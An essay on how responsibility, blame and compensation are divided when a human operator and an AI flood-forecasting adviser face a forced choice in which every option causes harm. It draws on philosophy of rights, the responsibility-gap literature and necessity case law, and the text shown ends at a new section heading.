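# Responsibility and blame in human-machine teams when every available option causes harm

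## A harmful choice shared by a person and a machine

Moral philosophy, law and safety engineering all study who is responsible when a person and an AI system cause harm together. Most of this work starts from an error, such as drone software that mistakes refugees for soldiers. A smaller part deals with forced choices, in which every option, including doing nothing, harms someone. In these cases there may be no mistake to blame anyone for, even though someone has lost a house or a relative. Most examples come from war. In a chapter on civilian harm by human-AI military teams, Devitt (2022) describes people in battle who often have no good options and must choose the least bad one with a poor understanding of what is happening. Forced choices can also arise in civilian work.

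### The dam

Suppose a river is in flood and the water behind a dam is still rising. One operator controls the spillway gate and works with an AI adviser, a program that forecasts the water level, calculates the consequences of each possible action and lists the options on a screen. The operator types in gauge readings and reports from the dam wall, and the adviser recalculates.

The screen shows two options. If the operator keeps the gate closed, the dam has a 90% chance of failing and killing 40 people. If the operator opens the gate, the water floods six homes on the spillway channel, with a 10% chance that one resident dies.

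A third option, a staged release through an upstream reservoir, would flood no homes and carry a 0.1% chance of dam failure. The adviser calculated this option too, but it fell below the display's cut-off, so the operator does not know about it.

| Option | On the screen? | Certain loss | Risk to life | Expected deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the gate closed | Yes | None | 90% chance of 40 deaths | 36 |
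| Open the gate | Yes | Six homes | 10% chance of one death | 0.1 |
| Staged release | No | None | 0.1% chance of 40 deaths | 0.04 |

Expected deaths are the number of possible deaths multiplied by their probability, so keeping the gate closed gives 0.9 × 40 = 36, which is 360 times as many as opening it. Opening the gate is plainly the lesser evil of the two options on the screen, meaning the option in a forced choice that does clearly less harm than the others. The staged release is better still, mainly because of the six homes. It saves only a further 0.06 of an expected death, and its worst outcome is 40 deaths, compared with one for opening the gate.

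With the gate closed, there is also a 10% chance that nobody is harmed. The two options on the screen are therefore a forced choice only if exposing people to a grave risk counts as harming them. That reading seems sensible, because if the wall happened to hold, an operator who had left 40 people to a 90% chance of drowning could hardly claim that one option had been harmless.

Suppose that the operator opens the gate and the one-in-ten chance comes up. Six homes flood and a resident drowns.

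### What makes the operator and the adviser a team

In *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind*, Walker-Munro and Assaad (2022) looked for a definition of a human-machine team on which to base a theory of legal liability, and found no agreed one. Some definitions require a goal that neither side could reach alone. This is too narrow, because it would exclude a person and a computer who share the driving of a car, which each can drive without the other. Another definition requires each side to make up for the other's limits. It fits badly when an operator at home watches over an armed drone abroad, because the two share a goal but their relation looks more like supervision.

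Walker-Munro and Assaad draw the idea of two-way communication from the military and civilian literature. They define a human-machine team as a "bi-directional combination" of human and machine capabilities working towards a shared goal, meaning that the person and the machine pass information both ways. The dam operator and the adviser qualify, but an operator with a simple flood siren would not, because nothing the operator does changes what the siren signals.

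Two-way communication matters for blame because the human and the machine each shape what the other contributes. Walker-Munro and Assaad give three hypothetical cases. A pilot bombs a convoy that sensor drones have classed as a military target, and the vehicles turn out to hold refugees. The captain of a destroyer overrules an automated system that has correctly rated an approaching aircraft as harmless, and shoots down an ally. A soldier kills a comrade after enemy hackers feed false warnings through the platoon's robot. A human fired in every case, so having a human "in the loop" did not prevent the harm. But no one could explain the pilot's act without mentioning the drones, and the captain's error was to ignore the machine. All three cases involve an error or a cyberattack, while the dam case need not involve either.

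### How the good options went missing

Someone looking only at the operator's screen cannot tell why it shows two bad options. There are three possible explanations, and who an inquiry should investigate depends on which one is true.

Perhaps no good option ever existed. If there had been no upstream reservoir, the dam had been sound, and the storm had exceeded any on record, the flood alone would have forced the choice. An investigator would then trace the resident's drowning back to the weather alone.

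Perhaps earlier decisions removed the good options. The upstream reservoir's managers may have kept it full all winter to sell more electricity, leaving no room for a staged release, or the local council may have let people build on the spillway channel. The operator faces the same two options with the same probabilities on the night of the flood, but other people helped create the situation.

A choice may also seem forced because the operator cannot see a good option that exists. This happened in the case described, where a call to the upstream reservoir would have spared the six homes.

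Real cases will mix these. Somebody chose the display's cut-off before the flood, so the hidden option also results from an earlier decision. But when the reservoir is full, nothing can be done on the night, whereas a better display could have shown the hidden option, or a more suspicious operator could have found it.

### Justification and excuse

A person accused of causing harm can offer a justification, which denies that the act was wrong, or an excuse, which denies that they were responsible for it. The philosopher J. L. Austin made this distinction famous in *A Plea for Excuses* (1961). Prospect's *Everyday philosophy* column retells his example of a dropped tea tray. Someone who dropped it on purpose, to distract the people present from an emotional outburst that was about to happen, has a justification, while someone who dropped it because a wasp stung them has an excuse.

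At the dam, "forty people would probably have died" is a justification for opening the gate. "My hand slipped" would be an excuse.

The hidden staged release makes the operator's defence harder to classify. Given what the screen showed, opening the gate was right. Given all the facts, it cost six homes and a life when a better course was available. If the rightness of an act depends on the evidence the agent had, the operator has a justification. If it depends on how things really stood, the operator has only the excuse of not knowing. The label matters to the resident's family, since an excuse concedes that the act was wrong and a justification does not. (Even a justification may not end the matter, because a justified act can still infringe someone's right.)

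*Being Fully Excused* argues that philosophers cannot distinguish the two defences in the usual way, by appealing to a separate, identifiable set of excusing considerations, and that they need another way. The dam example lends this argument some support, because the operator's ignorance of the staged release can serve in either defence.

### Three conditions of blame

Whether an excuse succeeds depends on what blame requires. Matthias gives a widely used account in *The responsibility gap* (2004), where an agent is responsible only if he knows the particular facts surrounding his action, can freely form a decision to act, and can select from a suitable set of alternatives based on those facts. Walker-Munro and Assaad break this into knowledge, suitable alternatives and freedom to choose, and apply all three to teams. Other writers' conditions differ slightly. Devitt requires awareness of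 the situation, the capability to intervene and autonomy over the decision. The philosopher Trystan Goetze uses two conditions, control and knowledge, in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the American Philosophical Association's blog.

The operator knew everything on the screen but didn't know about the staged release. Such ignorance normally protects a person from blame, but Devitt makes an exception for people whose own actions kept them from being properly informed. The exception would cover an operator who had raised the display's cut-off last month to remove clutter, but not one who had never heard of the cut-off.

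The requirement of a suitable alternative is the hardest part of the theory to apply to forced choices. If a suitable alternative is any act the person could have performed, the operator had one, which was to keep the gate closed. If it must be an act that harms nobody, the screen showed none, and the condition fails for every forced choice. Walker-Munro and Assaad judge suitability partly by what the person believed and partly by the social setting. They add that having no suitable alternative does not always clear the person who acted. That seems right for the dam, since it would be odd to treat the operator as blameless for *keeping* the gate closed merely because the other option was also harmful.

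Nobody threatened the operator, but freedom of choice comes in degrees. Walker-Munro and Assaad accept that an extreme emergency, or a very close coupling of human and machine, can leave no valid freedom of choice, and they expect much less of it in a combat zone than in an office. A control room during a flood falls somewhere between the two. They also ask whether a machine that presents only one acceptable option has in effect already decided, which matters here because the staged release was hidden from the operator. They propose weighing all three conditions together to reach a degree of liability, with an allowance for the machine's effect on the human's decision.

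### Five senses of responsibility

"Who is responsible?" can mean several things, and people arguing about an accident often answer different questions. In July 2023, four British research teams from computer science, robotics, philosophy, law and the social sciences met to find common ground on AI. RAi UK's *Edinburgh declaration on responsibility for responsible AI* describes how they produced the resulting statement. The declaration distinguishes five senses of "responsible", which Devitt sets out in a later version of the chapter on civilian harm.

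| Sense | The question | At the dam |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal | What made this happen? | The rain, the opened gate, the houses in the channel and the display's cut-off |
| Moral | Who must answer for it? | The operator for opening the gate; whoever chose the cut-off for what it hid |
| Legal | Who is liable? | Possibly the dam's owner, if a court finds that it failed in a duty to the residents |
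| Role | Whose job was it to act? | The operator's, to keep the dam standing; somebody else's, to check what the display leaves out |
| Virtue | How trustworthy is this person or body? | Depends on whether the owner rehearsed for floods, and whether it faces the six households afterwards |

The declaration also treats responsibility as a relation in which one is responsible *to* someone. The operator was responsible to the 40 people at risk from a dam failure and to the residents of the channel, and could not fully meet both responsibilities.

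Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, give conditions for the first four senses and treat virtue separately. They count something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. Opening the gate is a cause by this test, and so is the presence of houses in the channel, since no homes would flood without them. Because the test is so broad, they treat causing a harm as necessary for blame or liability but never sufficient. An AI system can be a cause and can have tasks, but Porter and colleagues hold that it cannot bear legal responsibility, because no legal system treats AI systems as legal persons, or moral responsibility, because it cannot choose not to act as it does.

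They propose that a fair role should be clear, suited to its context, achievable, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. The operator had to protect both the town and the people in the channel. Those duties were compatible on most days, but they conflicted in the flood as the screen presented it, which suggests that whoever wrote the job description had not considered floods like this one.

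In English-speaking legal systems, the most relevant claim would be negligence. Porter and colleagues list its elements: a duty of care, a breach of it, harm that the breach caused, and harm of the kind the duty covers. A flooded household could prove breach more easily if it could point to the cut-off. Good intentions may help a defendant less than one would think. Walker-Munro and Assaad cite a 1785 Pennsylvania case in which a man named Caldwell had built a wharf on public property. The court rejected his defence that the local community had asked for the wharf and benefited from it, because he had infringed a common right.

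Within moral responsibility, Porter and colleagues distinguish being the author of an act from deserving blame for it, and this is the most useful distinction for forced choices. A person is the author of a harm if they caused it voluntarily and could reasonably have foreseen it, and others may then ask for their reasons. To deserve resentment or punishment, the person must also have failed in a moral duty or in the care that people owe one another. The operator is clearly the author of the flooding, because they foresaw it and could have kept the gate closed. Nothing in the case as described shows a lack of care. The six households may therefore fairly ask the operator to explain the decision, even though they may have no grounds for blame.

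### The responsibility gap

The best-known problem about blame and machines concerns cases where nobody meets the conditions for blame. Matthias starts from the ordinary rule for machines. While a machine works as its manual describes, the operator is responsible for what it does, because they accepted that responsibility by switching it on. If the machine departs from the manual, the manufacturer is responsible. Some losses are accidents with no one at fault, and society bears their cost, for instance through insurance.

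Machines that keep learning after they leave the factory are a problem for this rule. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that judges terrain from its own past experience and drives into a hole. The operator did not command it to go there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was appropriate and correctly written, and that the vehicle acted on data it had gathered on Mars. Other examples are a lift system that has adapted its own settings and strands an executive on the 34th floor, and a robot pet that teaches itself to gallop and injures a child. Since such systems learn by trial and error, mistakes are part of how they work. Matthias calls cases in which nobody has enough control over a machine's actions to assume responsibility for them the "responsibility gap". Society must then either give up these machines, which Matthias thinks is unrealistic, or face the gap.

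Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, brings the argument to war with a harder case. An autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. There was no targeting error; the machine had reasons, though none that could justify the killing. Sparrow tries three candidates for blame:

- The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned buyers that the system could attack the wrong targets, and an autonomous system can by its nature make choices its makers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do.
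- The commanding officer accepted a risk, much as an officer does who orders artillery fire. The comparison weakens as the weapon gains autonomy, because a machine that really chooses its own targets is no longer under the officer's control.
- The machine cannot be a proper object of punishment unless it can suffer in a way that people find morally compelling, and Sparrow sees no prospect of that in the foreseeable future.

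Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are autonomous enough to escape their commanders' control but not enough to be held responsible for what they do. Sparrow argues that a just war requires someone who can be held responsible for each death, so deploying the weapons would be unethical. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens accept this requirement but reject the conclusion. They propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility for the machine's actions, as if signing a "blank check".

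Sparrow thinks that giving a human the final decision does not remove the problem. A fighter pilot, for example, may rely on a computer that turns radar data into icons marked friend or foe. If the icons are wrong, it is unclear whether the pilot is responsible for the deaths that follow. The dam operator relies on the same kind of display. More recent work extends the idea to mixed teams in general. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an "accountability gap" in which people lose track of who owns the final decision. The gap grows when several AI agents, their tools and their human supervisors all contribute.

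### When the machine works perfectly

In the version of the dam case where no good option ever existed, the adviser's forecast was accurate, and the operator understood it and acted in time. A resident still drowned, an outcome shown on the screen with a probability of 10%. Matthias's gap does not arise, because the machine did nothing unpredictable. Neither does Sparrow's, because a person made the decision on good information and for reasons that most people would accept. The operator can be held responsible, but seems to have done nothing wrong.

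Matthias comes nearest to this with a program that diagnoses lung cancer. Its designers chose the lesser evil in advance by making it err towards false alarms, because a missed cancer is worse than a needless fright. But the program harms patients by misdiagnosing them, whereas at the dam harm can occur without any error. Goetze notes in passing that technically correct outputs can also do harm and that someone needs to be accountable then too. Sparrow holds that the relatives of an enemy killed in war are entitled to know who was responsible and for what reasons. Sparrow tests this principle on a war crime but does not restrict it to unlawful killings.

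Another use of "responsibility gap" applies more closely to forced choices. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025), a formal study of group decisions, uses the term for cases where no agent is counterfactually responsible for the outcome, meaning roughly that no agent could have prevented it. Whether the dam case has such a gap depends on how one describes the outcome. The operator could have prevented the flooding of the six homes by keeping the gate closed, but neither option on the screen would have ensured that nobody came to harm.

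Here too, the adviser may have been working to specification when it hid the staged release, because the cut-off was part of the design. Under the ordinary rule that Matthias describes, the operator is responsible when a machine works to specification. The operator would then have to answer for not choosing an option that the specification kept off the screen, which seems unfair.

There are five competing views on what to say about the operator and to the drowned resident's family. The first is that the operator chose rightly and deserves no blame, but that someone still owes the family something. The second is that the human who makes the final decision must answer for the harm, whatever the machine contributed. The third, which is more radical, is that machines should make such choices and no one should be blamed for the result. The fourth is that the blame belongs to the people whose decisions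 before the flood left the operator without a good option. The fifth, which some philosophers defend, is that the team as a whole, or even the machine, can deserve blame.

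## The view that the right choice earns no blame but something is owed to the person harmed

On the first of the five views, the operator is blameless but someone still owes repair, meaning compensation, an apology or an explanation. Philosophers of rights have developed this view in the most detail, mostly with examples about runaway trolleys and a cabin in the mountains. They largely agree that a person who takes the lesser evil is not to blame, but they agree much less about why anyone should owe repair for a right act, and who should owe it.

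### When the lesser evil is permissible

People can lose a right not to be harmed if they consent to the harm, as boxers do, or if they forfeit the right, as a gunman does by attacking someone. The residents of the spillway channel did neither, so anyone who defends flooding their homes needs a lesser-evil justification, the claim that setting aside someone's right is permissible because it prevents a much greater harm.

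Gordon-Solmon and Pummer, in *Lesser-Evil Justifications* (2022), give two conditions for justifiably acting against a right to prevent harm. Doing so must be the only way to prevent the harm, and the harm must be great enough compared with the strength of the right. In the well-known case they use, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. A pedestrian can pull a switch and send it down a sidetrack, where it will kill one workman who is stuck there. Most philosophers who think rights limit the pursuit of good outcomes also think the pedestrian may pull the switch. In a variant, the pedestrian can stop the trolley only by pushing the workman in front of it. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer hold that five lives are not enough to justify the push, because the right not to be killed as a means of saving others is stronger than the right not to be killed as a side effect.

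The dam case resembles the switch case. Opening the gate would have saved the town just as well if the channel had been empty, so the operator did not use the residents as a means. Kamm (2024), in a Tanner lecture that discusses the trolley problem, mentions a very similar case in which someone could redirect a flood from a large city towards a country town with few people in it. Kamm asks whether redirecting the flood might be permissible even if killing people in some other way to stop it would not be.

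The act is permissible only because of the people it saves, which is why the numbers matter so much. Someone fighting off murderers may kill five of them to save one life, since each attacker has forfeited a right, but nobody may flood six homes just to keep six others dry.

If both conditions hold, the operator has neither failed in a moral duty nor lacked care, and Porter and colleagues require one of these failures for blame. If the operator opened the gate mainly to spite a neighbour in the channel, the act would still be justified, but the neighbour could fairly resent the attitude behind it. If the display hid a staged release, the first condition holds only on the evidence that the operator had.

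### Whether the operator could have refused

Suppose that the operator had looked at the two options and left the gate closed, unwilling to risk drowning anyone by their own act. Philosophers have usually treated the lesser evil as optional, so that the pedestrian may pull the switch but may also leave it alone. Frowe (2018), in *Lesser-Evil Justifications for Harming*, argues that the pedestrian must pull it. She regards such cases as rescues that happen to harm someone, and people ordinarily have a duty to rescue. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer set out her argument in three premises:

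1. A person must minimise harm to others if they can do so without violating anyone's rights and without bearing an unreasonable cost.
2. Pulling the switch minimises harm and violates nobody's rights. (To violate a right is to act against it *without* justification, and the pedestrian has a justification.)
3. Pulling the switch does not impose an unreasonable cost on the pedestrian.

It follows that the pedestrian must pull the switch.

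Every premise has critics. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who did much to shape the debate, came to believe that pulling the switch does violate the workman's rights. Alec Walen and David Wasserman reject the third premise because pulling the switch makes the pedestrian a killer, which they think is too much to force on anyone. Frowe's own limit on the harm a person must accept to help others is demanding. In Epoché Magazine's *Self Defense, Necessary Force and the Ethics of Modern Warfare*, she says that she must save a drowning stranger even if it means breaking an arm, but not if it means losing a leg. She bases the limit on the idea that people are not mere tools for the greater good, and in *Help! The Ethics of Rescue* she builds a general theory of rescue on it. It is hard to say how having killed someone compares with these injuries, and some people would give up a leg to avoid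 it.

Gordon-Solmon and Pummer accept the second and third premises but reject the first. Frowe allows that if the reasons for and against causing the harm are exactly balanced, a person may do either. The first premise should therefore require a person to minimise harm only when the reasons to do so *outweigh* the reasons not to. Frowe can reply that exact balance is rare, because saving even one more person's leg would break it. But reasons can also be roughly balanced, in which case a small improvement on one side does not settle the matter. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer give the example of someone torn between careers in corporate law and philosophy, who would still be undecided if the law firm offered a slightly higher salary. Similarly, the reasons to save five people might roughly balance the reasons not to kill the workman, and so might the reasons to save six.

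They add a simple model. If saving N lives is enough to make it permissible to act against a right, then saving more than M times N lives makes it a duty. They set M at 5 and pick values of N for illustration, which gives the following ranges for killing one person.

| How the one person dies | Wrong | Optional | Required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As a side effect (the switch) | Fewer than 3 lives saved | 3 to 15 | More than 15 |
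| As a means (the push) | Fewer than 100 lives saved | 100 to 500 | More than 500 |

At the dam, keeping the gate closed means 360 times as many expected deaths as opening it. That is far above the ratio of 15 in the table, which applies here if risks of death trade off in the same proportion as certain deaths. The six homes count against opening the gate, but hardly enough to make up the difference. An operator who kept it closed would therefore act wrongly on either view, and would need an excuse, such as panic, to escape blame for what followed.

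The dispute would matter if the numbers were closer. Suppose a failed dam would certainly kill five people and an open gate would certainly kill one. Frowe would say the operator must open the gate. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer would say the operator may refuse and let the five die, and would be blameless for doing so.

*Must we turn the trolley?* (2023) also rejects Frowe's first premise, and adds an argument of Kamm's that not turning the trolley is permissible. In *How (and How Not) to Defend Lesser-Evil Options*, Gordon-Solmon (2023) develops three compatible accounts of why acting on the lesser evil may be optional. The objection seems to defeat the first premise as worded. The remaining disagreement is about how wide the optional range is, which nobody has a way to measure.

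The operator's choice of job also supports Frowe's conclusion. The pedestrian happened to be standing by a switch, but the operator accepted work that includes opening gates in floods. An operator who could never bring themselves to flood the channel should probably have told the dam's owner before the storm.

### Why a right act can leave a debt

The philosopher Joel Feinberg gave the standard example of a permissible act that seems to require amends. A hiker caught in a mountain blizzard knocks at a cabin, breaks in when nobody answers, and eats the owner's food and burns the furniture to stay alive. Almost everyone thinks the hiker may do this, and most people think the hiker should pay for the damage afterwards.

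Shafer-Landau, in *Specifying Absolute Rights* (1995), shows why the case is puzzling. The owner has an exclusive right to use the cabin. Other people therefore have a duty not to use it without permission, which makes such use impermissible. Yet the hiker's use was permissible, so these claims cannot all be true.

Feinberg and Thomson hold that the owner kept the right throughout the storm and that the hiker permissibly acted against it. In Thomson's terms, which are now standard, to *infringe* a right is to act against it and to *violate* it is to do so without justification, so the hiker infringed the owner's right but did not violate it. The debt is the main evidence for this account. Spafford (2025) explains in *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism* that ordinary permissible acts create no duty to compensate, so the fact that the hiker owes the owner a new window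 suggests that the owner's right was still in force. On this account, the six households kept the rights to their homes, and the drowned resident kept the right to life, even though the operator was right to open the gate.

Shafer-Landau solves the puzzle by denying that the owner's right ever covered the emergency. Stated in full, the right is something like a right that others not use the cabin *unless they would otherwise die*, with further exceptions of the same kind. On this view, called specificationism, nobody may ever act against a right, but rights protect people less than is usually assumed. It implies that the residents of the channel never had a right that nobody flood their homes to save 40 lives.

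Feinberg objected that no one has listed all the exceptions to a right, so people would not know what rights they have. Shafer-Landau replies that one can know most of what a right contains without knowing all of it. Thomson's deeper objection was that if we find the exceptions by first working out which acts are permissible, the right cannot explain why those acts are permissible. Shafer-Landau answers that a right might have a few general exceptions, which we could apply to new cases. He adds that Feinberg and Thomson have the same problem, since they must weigh the same considerations to decide when an infringement is justified.

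The objection that matters most for the dam is that if the hiker infringed no right, there seems to be no reason to owe compensation for the window. Shafer-Landau offers two examples to separate debts from infringements. A driver who fills up at a petrol station owes the owner money without having infringed any right. Someone who runs across a stranger's lawn to save a drowning child owes nothing, although Feinberg and Thomson would have to say that the runner infringed the stranger's right.

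Neither example transfers well to the dam. The driver agreed to buy the petrol, but the households had no say. The runner may owe nothing only because the grass is unharmed. If the quickest route had led through a greenhouse, the owner could reasonably ask the runner to pay for the damage. But Shafer-Landau is right that infringement alone cannot settle who pays or how much.

Walen objects to both accounts. In an interview with Marshall, in *On Permissible Killing*, he calls the idea of permissibly wronging someone obscure and misleading, because an act that wrongs a person should be impermissible. He also thinks the infringement account makes compensation too simple. It implies that people who have waived or forfeited a right are never due compensation, though sometimes they are, and that people who are due none had no right to begin with. He complains that specificationism reduces rights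 to labels for conclusions philosophers have reached by other means.

Walen starts instead from the claims that everyone affected by an act has on the person acting. These claims vary in strength, and only after weighing them can we say who has a right. The people below the dam had a claim that the operator open the gate, and the residents of the channel had a real but weaker claim that it stay closed. For Walen, whether people whose claims are outweighed are due compensation normally depends on whether the act moved somebody else's burden onto them. Opening the gate did, since the flood threatened the town and the operator sent it into the channel. The residents' claim to compensation is then normally against the people whose own claims justified the act, here the people below the dam.

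Philosophers in all three camps can therefore agree that the households should receive something. Walen's theory has the practical advantage of identifying who should pay.

### Who should pay

The question is harder than the hiker's case suggests, because the hiker chose to break in, broke the window and benefited. At the dam, different people fill these roles. The operator chose and acted, but may live on a hill 20 miles away and gain nothing from the town's survival.

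Many rights theorists accept what Spafford calls the compensation thesis: a person who infringes a right and thereby imposes a cost acquires a duty, which nobody else shares, to compensate the victim for at least part of it. Spafford tests the thesis on cases where someone acts wrongly through no fault of their own. In one, a computer glitch sends an email from a woman's account, giving a second person permission to do something. That person does it in good faith and causes her serious losses. Three statements about the case each seem plausible:

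- The person who trusted the email wronged the woman, because she never gave permission.
- Whoever wrongs someone must compensate them.
- It would be unfair to make a careful person bear the whole cost of the glitch, and no acceptable theory of rights would require it.

The claims contradict one another, and Spafford gives up the second. The philosopher Renée Jorgensen would give up the third instead, because she argues that we cannot judge in isolation whether it is fair to make the careful person pay. Spafford replies that her argument rests on a false dilemma. At the dam, at least, the owner or the town could pay instead of the operator or the households.

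Spafford's second argument is that the compensation thesis conflicts with luck egalitarianism, roughly the view that justice requires us to correct inequalities that come from bad luck. The operator who happened to be on duty that night was also unlucky, so moving the whole loss from six unlucky households to one unlucky employee does not make the outcome fairer.

Thomson avoids the contradiction in another way. She accepts the compensation thesis but exempts people who infringe a right blamelessly. Spafford points out that she gives no principled reason for the exemption, and he offers his own arguments as one. "Blameless" here covers only people whose evidence misled them into thinking that a wrong act was permissible. The hiker still has to pay, even though nobody would blame them, because the break-in really was permissible and the hiker knew how it would harm the owner. The operator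 is exempt if the screen hid a staged release that would have flooded no homes and they had no reason to suspect the display. If no better option existed, the operator is in the hiker's position, except that someone else benefited.

This is a good reason to look to the beneficiaries. *Permissible Rights Infringements, Benefits, and Compensation* (2021) argues that they have a special duty to relieve the victim's harm, and that this duty is especially strict because victim and beneficiaries stand in a tragic relationship. The chapter rejects two simpler grounds for making them pay, including the principle that whoever benefits should pay. Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Compensation & Proportionality in War*, puts the duty on people who both authorise or commit the infringement and benefit from it. That description fits the dam's owner well, since the owner gives operators the authority to open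 the gate, and opening it saved the owner's dam.

Bazargan-Forward also argues that the duty remains if the unjust aggressor, who should have paid, cannot or will not pay. In the dam case, the owner would still owe the households compensation even if the developer who had built in the channel should have paid them but was bankrupt.

Paying afterwards may even be part of what makes the act justified. A lesser-evil justification requires that no less harmful option would prevent the greater harm. Opening the gate and compensating the households is less harmful than opening it without compensating them, and it saves the town equally well. An owner who plans never to pay has therefore passed over a less harmful option.

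Some victims may have gained overall from the act that harmed them. If a dam failure would have destroyed the channel along with the town, the households along the channel would have lost their homes anyway, and perhaps their lives. The owner's lawyers might then argue that the operator left those residents better off. Eggert (2024), in *Compensating beneficiaries*, answers a similar argument about military rescues in which soldiers save people from atrocities but injure some of them or destroy their homes. Eggert argues that such people can have a claim to compensation even if they owe their lives to the rescue. To measure their loss, we should sometimes ask what other people *ought* to have done, instead of what would have happened without the rescue. The duty to pay need not fall on the rescuers.

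If the managers of the upstream reservoir should have left room for floodwater, the households' loss should be measured against a dry house, and it is large. The method seems less helpful if the storm alone forced the choice, since nobody should have acted differently. In that case, the households' claim would have to rest on Walen's ground, that they bore a burden that would otherwise have fallen on others.

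### How courts have treated necessity

Courts have faced all of these issues, and they have been much readier to excuse damage to property than killing.

The closest match to the hiker is *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.*, a 1910 Minnesota Supreme Court case. A steamship was unloading at a dock in Duluth when a storm made it unsafe to leave. The crew kept the ship tied up, replacing the ropes as they wore through, and the waves drove it against the dock, causing $500 of damage. The court accepted that the crew had acted prudently but made the ship's owner pay, because the crew had deliberately saved the ship at the dock's expense. It compared them to a starving man, who may take food without guilt but should pay for it once he can. Two judges dissented, arguing that people who build docks take the risk of storms.

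The ship's owner in *Vincent* was protecting its own property, so the case is a weaker precedent for the six households than it looks. American courts have traditionally been more lenient with people who destroy property to protect the public. In *Surocco v. Geary* (1853), the chief magistrate of San Francisco had ordered a house blown up to stop a fire from spreading, and the California Supreme Court held that he did not have to compensate its owner. A dam operator who saves a town is more like the magistrate than the ship's crew. Applying the same rule is fair to the operator, but it leaves the households with nothing unless they can find someone else to pay.

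Necessity has been much less successful as a defence to murder. *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884) concerned two shipwrecked English sailors who had killed a 17-year-old cabin boy after almost three weeks in a lifeboat and, with a third man, eaten him. A ship picked up the survivors four days later. The judges held that necessity could not justify the killing, and asked who was fit to judge such a necessity or to compare the value of lives. They sentenced the men to death, but the Crown showed mercy and reduced the sentence to six months in prison.

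The sailors used the boy as a means of survival, so the case resembles the push more than the switch. English courts have not applied the rule to every killing. In *Re A* (2000), the Court of Appeal allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins because both would otherwise die, even though the operation would kill the weaker twin. The dam operator's case is even less like that of Dudley and Stephens, because the operator did not want to kill anyone, and acting with a 10% chance of causing a death falls well short of the intention that English law requires for murder.

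The German Constitutional Court came closest to rejecting the lesser-evil justification itself. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Germany passed a law that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked aircraft if the hijackers meant to use it to kill people. In February 2006 the court struck this power down. It held that the state would be treating innocent passengers as mere objects, contrary to their dignity and right to life, even if they had only minutes left to live. The judges also doubted that officials could know in time what was happening on board. They left open how the criminal law should judge a pilot who fired anyway, so the pilot might still have an excuse for an act the state could not authorise.

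Standing orders to open a gate in a flood are easier to defend. They do not direct an attack at anyone, most residents will probably survive, and the dam's owner can warn people to leave. Software that opens gates by comparing how many people would die on each side is more troubling, because the state or the owner would have decided in advance whose lives to sacrifice to save others.

### If the adviser opened the gate itself

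So far, the choice and its justification have been a person's. Now suppose that the owner had connected the adviser to the gate's motor, and the adviser opened the gate while the operator slept. In *Autonomised harming*, Eggert (2023) asks how the theory of rights can handle such a case. A right not to be harmed normally corresponds to someone's duty not to do the harm, and violating the right means breaching that duty. AI systems have no duties, so if a harm cannot be traced to any human's breach of duty, it is unclear how the victim's rights could have been violated. Eggert considers three answers and finds each inadequate.

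The households have a right not to be flooded, and Eggert thinks that harming people who have such rights should have consequences, including a duty of repair. On this view, the flooding differs from bad luck such as a lightning strike, after which nobody owes the victims repair.

Perhaps something without moral agency can violate rights, as Thomson once held. This would give the households a claim, but most philosophers reject the view. Jeff McMahan objected that a falling boulder or a charging tiger cannot be subject to a moral constraint, so it cannot violate a right.

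The owner could also program the adviser to behave as though it had duties. Eggert replies that someone who complies with a duty does the right thing knowingly and for the right reasons. She describes moral receptiveness as the capacity to recognise the moral features of a situation, reason about them, and care about getting the decision right. In her view, current AI systems lack this capacity, and choices that infringe innocent people's rights as a lesser evil are among those where it probably matters most.

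For the dam, the easiest solution is one that Eggert mentions before turning to harder cases. Somebody decided to connect the adviser to the motor, and that person does have duties. They have to justify a policy of letting the adviser open the gate whenever its forecasts cross some threshold, including the errors it will make. They cannot plead the lesser evil for one night's flood, because they knew nothing about it.

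Such a policy need not follow the rules for human choices. Francis and Karhu (2023), in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, argue that it is sometimes permissible to program a machine to do what it would be wrong for a person to do. Eggert expects the rules for autonomous weapons to be stricter than those for soldiers, because a soldier who kills an innocent person may have an excuse, such as duress or confusion, and a machine cannot. She also worries that delegating forbidden acts might make them permissible, if they are wrong partly because of something about the person who does them. But if Walen is right that the debt comes from moving a burden from one group of people to another, the households have the same claim to repair whether a person or a machine opened the gate.

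### What the six households can ask for

Because the operator caused the flooding, they should first explain to the households what the screen showed, how long there was to decide and why the gate opened. Many people in the operator's place would also want to say they were sorry, which is part of the moral remainder that even the best choice can leave. Saying so need not be an admission of fault. The operator owes no money because they did not gain from the flood and, on the facts as described, were not careless.

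The adviser owes nothing because it has nothing to give. An opinion piece in Undark (2026) argues that AI agents in general can produce reasons and simulate regret but cannot repair damage, apologise or ask forgiveness. If the adviser drafted a letter of condolence, the letter's worth would depend entirely on the person who signed it. However, the owner should give the households the adviser's log of every option it calculated, including any it did not display.

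The owner should pay most of the money, at least at first. In principle, everyone whose life the open gate protected owes a share, but this works badly in practice. If each home costs £300,000 to replace, the bill is £1.8 million, or £45,000 for each of the 40 people who would otherwise probably have died. Some of them could not pay, and the households should not have to chase them. The owner can pay at once and recover the cost through water charges or from an insurer, which spreads it over thousands of people.

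If a staged release was possible and the display hid it, the owner also owes the households an apology, which should now admit fault for the cut-off. An operator who had raised the cut-off themselves would owe one too, because the exemption for blameless infringement would no longer cover them.

The family of the drowned resident has the strongest claim but the least to gain from pressing it. The owner can pay for the funeral and replace the resident's lost income, but money cannot undo the death. A truthful account of the night may matter more to the family, and only the operator and the owner can give it.

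## The view that the human who decides must answer for the harm

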